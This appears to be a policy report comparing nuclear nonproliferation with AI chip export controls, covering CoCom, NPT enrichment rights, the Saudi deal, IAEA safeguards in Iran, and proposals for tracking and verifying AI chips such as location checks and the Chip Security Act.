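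Shifting American policy makes it harder for allies to judge what they are being asked to give up. According to Chatham House, Washington scrapped a global framework for AI chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China, while Congress was pushing for tighter controls. A Dutch minister has to explain to voters why ASML should give up sales of older machines to China while Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips there.

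### Dependence on Russian enrichment

Western countries also depend on a nuclear supplier they no longer trust. Russia used to provide about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers possible until the start of 2028. Russia responded that November by restricting its exports to the United States.

The waivers end before Urenco and Orano finish their planned expansions, but power companies hold stocks of fuel, so a shortage would develop slowly. It would affect the price of electricity rather than anyone's ability to make a bomb.

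Russia's reliability as a nuclear supplier matters more for proliferation. Russia still has reasons to oppose new nuclear states, but it now weighs them against other interests. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of a UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was supplying Russia with ammunition for the war in Ukraine. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus, so Russia can block new rules there, as it can in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

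The United States weakened its position as an enrichment supplier in 1974, when it stopped taking new orders because its plants had no spare capacity. European governments were already planning their own plants, and the decision gave them another reason to build. Within a decade the United States had lost much of its control over other countries' fuel.

### What CoCom suggests about today's controls

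The closest precedent for today's chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that controls tend to expand, that the target finds ways around them, and that enforcing them divides allies.

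CoCom's lists grew because civilian technology often had military uses and because politicians competed to look tough. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers sold in shops. American chip controls also expanded in 2023 and 2024, and may expand again through the MATCH Act. But the later limits on immersion machines had a narrower purpose. They were meant to close a way round the EUV ban, and they cover equipment that China still cannot make in volume. Controls can also loosen when a president sees an advantage in it, as the H200 decision shows.

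Western technology controls leaked during the Cold War, but EUV machines are less exposed to the same kinds of leak. The Soviet Union had about 1,000 KGB officers stealing technology by the early 1980s. According to a Pentagon estimate, Soviet acquisitions helped cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. In the best-known breach, the Japanese company Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which helped them build quieter submarines. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. EUV machines have only one supplier, so that kind of competition can't arise. Lind and Mastanduno's evidence of leaks to China is mostly about chips and design software, which are far easier to smuggle than a lithography machine.

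The comparison between the two targets, the Soviet Union and China, is more convincing. Soviet factories often failed to make good use of the technology they obtained, because managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from trying anything new. Chinese companies have repeatedly learned from foreign technology and then led the market, as they did with solar panels and batteries. Both products were easier to copy than an EUV machine, but a chokepoint that depends on the target's incompetence would have lasted much longer against the Soviet Union than it would against China.

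CoCom's worst quarrel began in 1981, when the United States imposed sanctions over martial law in Poland and extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher complained that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The allies quarrelled even though trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of their total trade and the Soviet army directly threatened most of them.

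The MATCH Act could start a similar dispute, but the Netherlands would find it harder to defy Washington. In the pipeline dispute, European companies already had some of the American turbine parts they needed, and a French company had a licence to make more. ASML needs a continuing supply of light sources from San Diego. The United States can therefore probably force the Dutch to comply, but doing so would give ASML and the Dutch government a strong reason to reduce their dependence on American technology.

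CoCom had one advantage over today's arrangements because its decisions applied to all members at once. Washington now negotiates with each ally separately, and Chinese companies buy what they can before the next government acts. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against a new CoCom. They fear a formal group would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China, and that some would refuse to join. Their concern is reasonable for a broad embargo, but only a few countries make the most important chip equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could coordinate the timing of their lithography rules without asking every ally to take sides.

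## How do states justify sensitive capacity on civilian grounds?

A supplier that wants to withhold enrichment or chipmaking equipment has to answer the buyer's civilian justification for it. A state seeking centrifuges can say it needs reactor fuel and cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. No similar treaty supports a state seeking a leading-edge fab, but its commercial case is usually much stronger.

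### Does Article IV include enrichment?

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties must exercise this right in line with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading or acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV also commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

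The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), does not contain the word "enrichment". Iran maintains that the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment, and the state-owned newspaper Iran Daily complains that other countries have treated Iran's peaceful nuclear work with suspicion for decades. American officials have usually denied that the treaty contains a right to enrich. Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators in 2013 that Article IV does not mention enrichment.

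The text better supports the broader reading. Article III lets parties supply non-nuclear-weapon states with equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium and plutonium, as long as the material is under safeguards. That provision would make little sense if those states could never enrich or reprocess. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which strongly criticizes the agreement, accepts that Saudi Arabia can legally enrich uranium under safeguards.

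But the right to enrich has limits. A state that enriches for a weapon breaks Article II, and the UN Security Council can order a state to stop, as it did with Iran in 2006. The treaty also does not oblige any particular supplier to sell centrifuges, so a state with the right to enrich may still find nobody willing to help.

### One plant, two uses

A centrifuge plant uses the same process to enrich uranium for reactors and for weapons, so a plant that could fuel a single large reactor could instead supply dozens of bombs a year. Reprocessing creates the same problem, since the plutonium it recovers for reactor fuel can also be used in a weapon.

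The commercial case for a new enrichment plant is often weak. One large reactor uses only about 0.2% of the world's enrichment capacity. At $200 per SWU, roughly the market price in 2025, a year's enrichment for that reactor costs about $28 million, so a country with one or two reactors would find it hard to recover the cost of its own plant.

Iran's civilian case was especially weak. Its only working power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel, and before June 2025 Iran's enrichment plants could have met only a third of that reactor's needs. Iran can reply that foreign suppliers have been unreliable. In the 1970s it bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, the company behind the French diffusion plant at Tricastin, but it received no enriched uranium from the plant after the 1979 revolution. That history helps explain why Iran wanted its own supply, but not why it enriched uranium to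 60%, a level Bushehr cannot use. Iran announced the 60% enrichment in 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz.

South Korea has a much stronger case. It has about 26 reactors, and those that use enriched fuel need more than 3 million SWU a year, all of it imported. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States, it can enrich only with American consent. In November 2025 the two governments announced that Washington would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. But fuel may not be South Korea's only reason to want enrichment. The same announcement backed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, and polls regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans want nuclear weapons.

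### Promises not to enrich

The United States sets conditions on its nuclear exports through bilateral deals called 123 agreements, named for Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act. Under the strictest version, the "gold standard", the buyer agrees not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms permanently in 2009, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*.

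Saudi Arabia refused to do the same. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle" and later said it would make reactor fuel from its own uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The 123 agreement that Saudi Arabia and the United States signed in July 2026 leaves that option open.

Saudi enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it is commercially viable, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). According to press reports cited in Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*, American companies and their suppliers would then build and control a plant limited at first to 5% enrichment, without sharing the technology. Another study would later consider raising the limit to 20%.

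The commercial case for Saudi enrichment is probably weak. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, which would need about 390,000 SWU a year, or 5% of the capacity of Orano's French plant. The Arms Control Association cites an international survey that called Saudi uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Exports could improve the commercial case, but a new plant would have to compete with the four large enrichers.

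Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did, and American intelligence assessed in September 2026 that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Foreign control of the technology would slow a Saudi weapon programme, because local engineers would learn less and might struggle to run the enrichment plant alone. But it would not stop the government from seizing the plant or its enriched uranium.

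Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the US civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia keeps the kingdom from building its programme with China or Russia, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. Senator Ed Markey, who wants to block the deal, doubts that a country with so much oil, gas, wind and sun needs nuclear electricity at all (The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

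Markey also predicts that Iran, the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey would demand equal terms, as Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports. The Emirates would have a basis for this demand, because their 2009 agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States treats another Middle Eastern country more generously.

In early December 2026 the Senate was preparing to vote on the deal, which was due to take effect mid-month. Even its opponents did not expect Congress to block it. President Trump says he will not complete it unless Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, though the deal's text contains no such condition.

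### Fuel banks and shared plants

If a state wants enrichment as insurance against a fuel cut-off, others can offer it a different kind of insurance. The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors paid about $150 million for it, and since the end of 2019 it has held 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor. A state can buy from the reserve at the market price, without giving up enrichment, if its supply has been interrupted for political reasons, it cannot get fuel elsewhere, and the IAEA has found no diversion of the state's nuclear material.

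Russia opened a similar reserve at Angarsk in 2010. No state is known to have drawn on either, probably because the ordinary fuel market works well. The reserves may reassure some buyers, but there is little evidence that they have persuaded any government to abandon an enrichment plan.

A state can own part of a shared enrichment plant without receiving the technology. Russia's international centre at Angarsk works this way, and Kazakhstan is one of the shareholders. In 2025 American negotiators proposed a regional enrichment consortium that would include Iran. The United States and Iran disagreed over whether Iran could keep enriching on its own soil, and Israel attacked Iran before they settled the question.

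Distrust can also block a simple exchange. In 2009 Iran negotiated over sending 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for its research reactor in Tehran. Iran wanted the fuel before it handed over its uranium, and the other governments wanted the uranium out first. The plan collapsed, and in 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself.

### Do nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons?

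Miller, the political scientist who studied American forecasts of proliferation, tested the fear behind these arrangements in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. He compared how often countries with and without such programmes began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000, how often they succeeded, and how the United States responded.

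| Measure | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting to pursue weapons in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Weapon programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American assessments that underestimated a weapon programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| American assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
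| Years of pursuing weapons under American nonproliferation sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The first row gives only weak support to the common fear that energy programmes lead to weapons, because 0.51% represents about four new weapon programmes and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual level. Controlling for wealth and industry, Miller estimated that an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by about 40%, while industrial capacity raised them sevenfold. None of his nine statistical models showed a reliable effect for energy programmes. Twenty-eight countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

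The study has too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. The 0.17% in the second row comes from one country, Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. It is safer to conclude that reactors do not usually lead to weapons than that they make weapons less likely.

Miller attributes this record to politics. Foreign governments watch an energy programme closely, though the table suggests their attention also produces false alarms. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. At a 1977 meeting on American nuclear demands, most Taiwanese officials wanted to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

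That leverage weakens once a country can make its own fuel. Miller's main comparison covers power reactors, not enrichment or reprocessing plants. He notes that India, Pakistan and South Africa used energy programmes to justify plants that later made material for weapons. His findings therefore support selling reactors with imported fuel much more than helping a customer enrich uranium.

Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons. Miller replies that more than 20 countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power never started building a power reactor. Both results can be right, because the agreements often cover research and training as well as electricity.

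### Countries that stop just short of a bomb

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without a bomb to make one fairly quickly. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, warned of "virtual" nuclear weapon states that would master enrichment or reprocessing while staying within the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state could therefore prepare legally and leave only when it was nearly ready.

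Japan justifies reprocessing as a way to recycle fuel and depend less on imported energy. Miller counts Japan as a country that never pursued nuclear weapons, but Japan has more latent capability than any other state without them. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The roughly 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each.

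Japan has had this capability for decades without building a bomb. Its nuclear industry has helped restrain it. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons because doing so could endanger their reprocessing plans. American protection and public opposition to nuclear weapons also restrain Japan, so its record is weak evidence about how Saudi Arabia would behave. South Korea and Iran have both cited Japan in arguing that they should be allowed the same technology.

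### Chip programmes need no treaty

No treaty gives a state the right to make chips or limits how many it can make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the infrastructure for training AI "largely unregulated" and proposes production limits and licences, drawing partly on the NPT. No government has adopted such a system.

A state denied technology has a little support in trade law. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security. The security exception in the trade rules names fissionable materials but not chips, so the United States has to rely on the exception's broader clauses. Even a Chinese victory would be hard to enforce, because the organisation's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

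Governments justify their chip programmes by citing jobs, growth and secure supply. China created a national chip fund in 2014, before the 2022 controls, and raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) for its third phase in 2024. That year it spent more on imported chips than on imported crude oil, so it had a strong economic reason to make more chips at home even without a military one.

Countries with better access to chips make the same argument. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants, and companies that accept them may not significantly expand advanced production in China for ten years. The EU Chips Act of 2023 aims for 20% of world production by 2030, though EU auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%. By spring 2025, Japan had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to Rapidus. None of these governments had to convince an international body that its fabs were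 peaceful.

Many smaller countries want "sovereign AI" because, Dylan argues, they assume they cannot rely on the United States or China for access to advanced systems. He points out that a country that builds its own data centres still depends on foreign hardware and maintenance.

Civilian demand for advanced fabs is very large. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI chip designers use only about a tenth of advanced processor dies, and that most of the rest go into phones, computers and other ordinary products. Critics therefore can't dismiss a planned 5 nm fab as uneconomic or suspicious, as they do an enrichment plant for two reactors. A government that blocks the fab also blocks much harmless business, which makes the controls more expensive and harder to defend to allies.

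### Would a guarantee of computing power work?

Some governments already offer access in exchange for restraint. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, subject to security conditions. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia was close to making its own advanced chips, so the restraint applied to choosing partners and securing technology rather than to building fabs.

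A supply guarantee meant to keep a state from building its own chip industry would have to replace something much more valuable than a domestic enrichment program. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a useful model for testing the idea, but several of its advantages would not carry over to chips.

A fuel bank can hold the same uranium for decades, while a chip bank would have to replace its stock every few years. It is also harder to decide in advance how many chips to stock. Engineers know how much fuel a reactor needs, but an AI company can nearly always use more chips. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, 20 times what donors gave for the fuel bank, and would still be a small fraction of what a large country might want.

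Cloud access would avoid ageing hardware, because the provider would replace it. But access would be easier to cut off, because a provider can close an account in minutes. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store fuel for several more years, so an embargo leaves time to find another supplier.

A utility that loses its Russian enrichment can turn to Urenco, Orano or perhaps China, but a state that loses access to the best AI chips has no comparable choice, because Nvidia and its main competitors are American and TSMC has to follow American rules. A guarantee of chip supply would therefore come from the US government, which is also the government most likely to break it.

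Nuclear suppliers have broken promises to supply fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export law, and American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s. The test gave American officials a good reason to stop, but the contract did not protect India from a change in American policy.

China has even more reason for doubt. When the United States lifted its 2025 block on Nvidia's H20 chip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Distrust was probably not their only motive, since they may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

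Technical controls on chips could make a guarantee safer for the supplier. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss offline licensing, in which a chip needs a periodic licence to keep working. A supplier could then sell more freely because it could disable the chips later. The buyer would be more exposed than with ordinary chips, which keep working after an embargo begins.

A more credible guarantee would deliver enough ordinary chips in advance to last through a dispute. The supplier would lose much of its leverage, and the buyer could use the chips for any purpose. The offer would appeal most to countries that could not build a competitive fab anyway. China would have to give up an industry it has funded for more than a decade in return for a promise from the government that cut it off.

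## Which chokepoints are easier to monitor?

A supplier that offers fuel or chips in return for restraint needs a way to check that the buyer keeps its promise. The IAEA has monitored nuclear material through safeguards for decades, but no international inspectorate does the same for chips. The nearest substitutes are the American export-control bureau and the companies that sell the hardware.

A complete check has three parts. Inspectors have to count the items, locate them, and find out what the owner is using them for.

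### How nuclear safeguards work

All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under IAEA safeguards, they declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Baker describes how inspectors then visit the declared plants, measure the material and compare each building with the layout the state submitted.

The accounts follow a simple formula:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

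The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be close to zero, but nobody can measure gas, liquid or powder exactly as it moves through a plant. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rely on annual accounts alone and also watch the plant between measurements.

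Inspectors rely on seals and cameras for much of their monitoring of nuclear material. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since inspectors last measured the contents, and a camera records activity around it. Together they provide what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which lets inspectors trust an old measurement without repeating it.

Environmental sampling can expose a false declaration. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the share of U-235 in any uranium particles they find. In January 2023, samples from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared only 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process. The method is extremely sensitive, but inspectors need access to the building to collect samples.

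Satellite images help inspectors decide where to look. They can show construction, traffic and tunnel entrances, but not what a plant is enriching under its roof.

The IAEA times its inspections according to how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, plutonium in used fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

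### Declared material and hidden plants

The strongest safeguards include extra inspection rights under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. Baker found no known major failure of these safeguards. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only a few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

The older version of nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones, including Iraq's. In each case, outsiders discovered the weapon programme or the state abandoned it before building a bomb. Iraq came close enough that governments greatly strengthened the safeguards.

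Small centrifuge plants are still the main weakness in monitoring enrichment, because they use little power and release few traces. The IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips about them. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building the Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site, but IAEA inspectors had not found it themselves, and Iran had told the IAEA about it only days before the announcement.

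The Additional Protocol makes an undeclared enrichment plant harder to hide by extending inspections to uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. The plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so a state has to conceal several activities at once. After Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, the IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuges the country was making.

### Iran after the attacks

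Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

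On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. These dates appear in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of the IAEA's latest report.

That report is dated 13 November 2026, 17 months after the first attack. In it, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or of about 8.6 tonnes at lower levels. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within a month.

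As Tabnak points out, being unable to rule out diversion does not prove that Iran diverted anything. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, notes that satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels there. But no satellite can show whether the vehicles are carrying uranium. Uranium is also hard to detect from a distance by its radiation, which is weak and easy to shield.

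The IAEA knows even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. The plant doesn't fit the usual distinction between declared and hidden plants, because Iran has declared it but inspectors have never seen it.

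Iran says it cannot discuss a return to normal inspections while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran said the reward might encourage inspectors to spy. It still lets inspectors visit the Bushehr power reactor.

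Iran's suspicion of inspectors predates the 2025 attacks. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop near Karaj in June 2021, Iran investigated whether the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras, which the agency firmly denied. Cameras help inspectors only if the state hands over the recordings, and Radio Farda's *آژانس* reported that by November Iran had withheld camera data for months. A senior diplomat said the agency could not tell whether the workshop was operating.

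In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Two months later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Safeguards had allowed the IAEA to report how much enriched uranium Iran held on the day of the first attack, but the agency could not update that figure without Iran's consent.

### EUV machines and fabs

An EUV machine is much easier to keep track of than a cylinder of uranium. ASML has sold only about 300, each weighing 180 tonnes, and it knows who bought them. Its engineers install and maintain the machines, so an owner could not easily move one without ASML noticing. Checking what a machine is used for is harder, since the same machine can print both phone chips and AI processors.

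These advantages apply only to machines that ASML built. The Shenzhen EUV prototype was not publicly known for most of 2025, even though it was large and the team bought foreign parts. Intelligence agencies may have known about it.

Immersion DUV machines are more numerous, but ASML's staff service them regularly, so the company can keep track of where they are. If the MATCH Act became law and American officials refused most requests to service machines in China, those machines would wear out sooner, but ASML would lose much of its ability to track them.

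A fab is difficult to hide. A large one can draw 100 megawatts or more, while a centrifuge plant that makes enough HEU for one bomb a year might need less than 30 kilowatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips below 14 nm in 2023, and research that rates the monitoring of new fab construction as technically ready. Satellite images and electricity data could show whether a known fab had closed.

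Outsiders have much more trouble working out what a fab produces. SMIC's main sites are publicly known, but estimates of its advanced capacity still differ by more than a factor of two. An inspector inside could check production records and the masks for each chip design, but chipmakers consider this information among their most valuable secrets.

Brazil objected to nuclear inspectors seeing its centrifuges, and in 2004 it reached an arrangement that let the IAEA verify the uranium without fully seeing the machines. Inspectors at chip fabs might likewise count wafers and finished dies without learning the manufacturing process. They would still need to know the yield, because a company could hide good chips by overstating its losses.

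### HBM and packaging lines

HBM and packaging lines have received much less attention. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, and none is specific to either step. Yet packaging is a convenient place to start counting because it combines the processor and memory into a single product. A regulator could assign each finished package an identifier and compare the number of packages with the number of dies and HBM stacks used.

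If a packaging plant received 800,000 HBM stacks and used eight per chip, it should account for about 100,000 chips, including defective ones. A large difference between the expected and reported totals would suggest missing chips or memory. This check would work best while three companies make nearly all HBM and could report their deliveries.

This kind of monitoring would work less well in China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory dies as ordinary DRAM, so outsiders can't tell from a factory building how much HBM it makes. They also don't know who makes the HBM in Huawei's own AI card, or whether the reported capacity of CXMT's Shanghai plant refers to stacks or wafers. One wafer holds enough memory dies for dozens of stacks.

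### Finding the chips

Finished AI chips are small, number in the millions and give off no radiation that a border sensor could detect. But once inspectors find them, chips are easier to account for than uranium or plutonium. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a unique identifier, so inspectors can count them without having to allow for the measurement errors that complicate nuclear accounting.

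A registry could record each chip from the factory to its disposal, and Ansari thinks this would need engineering work but no basic research. The first inventory would be the hardest to complete. The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa, where inspectors had to use old production records to check whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Chip inspectors could start with makers' sales records, but would then have to trace chips that buyers had resold or smuggled.

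Location verification could show when a registered chip leaves its approved site. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply sets a limit on the chip's distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, although network delays make the result too rough to tell which side of a land border a chip is on. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

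The method depends on the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting that key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If a chip never replied, the regulator would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

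Customers install Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from all of them. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because customers could decline to take part.

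Nvidia partly changed that on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

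Older chips are less well protected. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can collect data from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't confirm those chips' identity. It does not support the even older A100. Both the A100 and H100 have turned up in smuggling investigations.

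Nvidia's checks are also not independent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm. Investigators put Megaspeed's hardware purchases at $4.6 billion. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the firm over suspected diversion to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia may have counted correctly, but it has an interest in finding nothing wrong with a large customer.

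### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill required chipmakers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them. One sponsor, Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, had told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

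In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that basic tracking is practical, at least with customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work on customers determined to cheat.

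The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that this version did not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that it let the commerce secretary waive some rules. The bill also counted "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism and gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose requirements.

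*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a company can move its chips before an audit if it knows when the auditors are coming. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The Commerce Department could solve this problem by inspecting at random times.

In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It is not yet law.

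Enforcement would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose resources are already badly stretched, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Informants could help, as defectors have in nuclear cases. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The same article cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each.

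### Can anyone check what chips are doing?

Locating a chip doesn't reveal who is using it or for what. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet without moving any hardware. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 are meant to prevent this, but enforcing them requires information about customers as well as chips.

An inspector with a radiation detector can estimate uranium's enrichment level through a container wall. Inspectors have no equally simple way to tell what a chip is being used for, because the same hardware can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. The table gives Ansari's ratings of several methods.

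| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number of chips at a declared site | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | Presence of a large data centre | Ready for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Location tracking by software | Approximate location | Near-term |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training AI | Ready if the provider cooperates |
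| On-chip metering | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |

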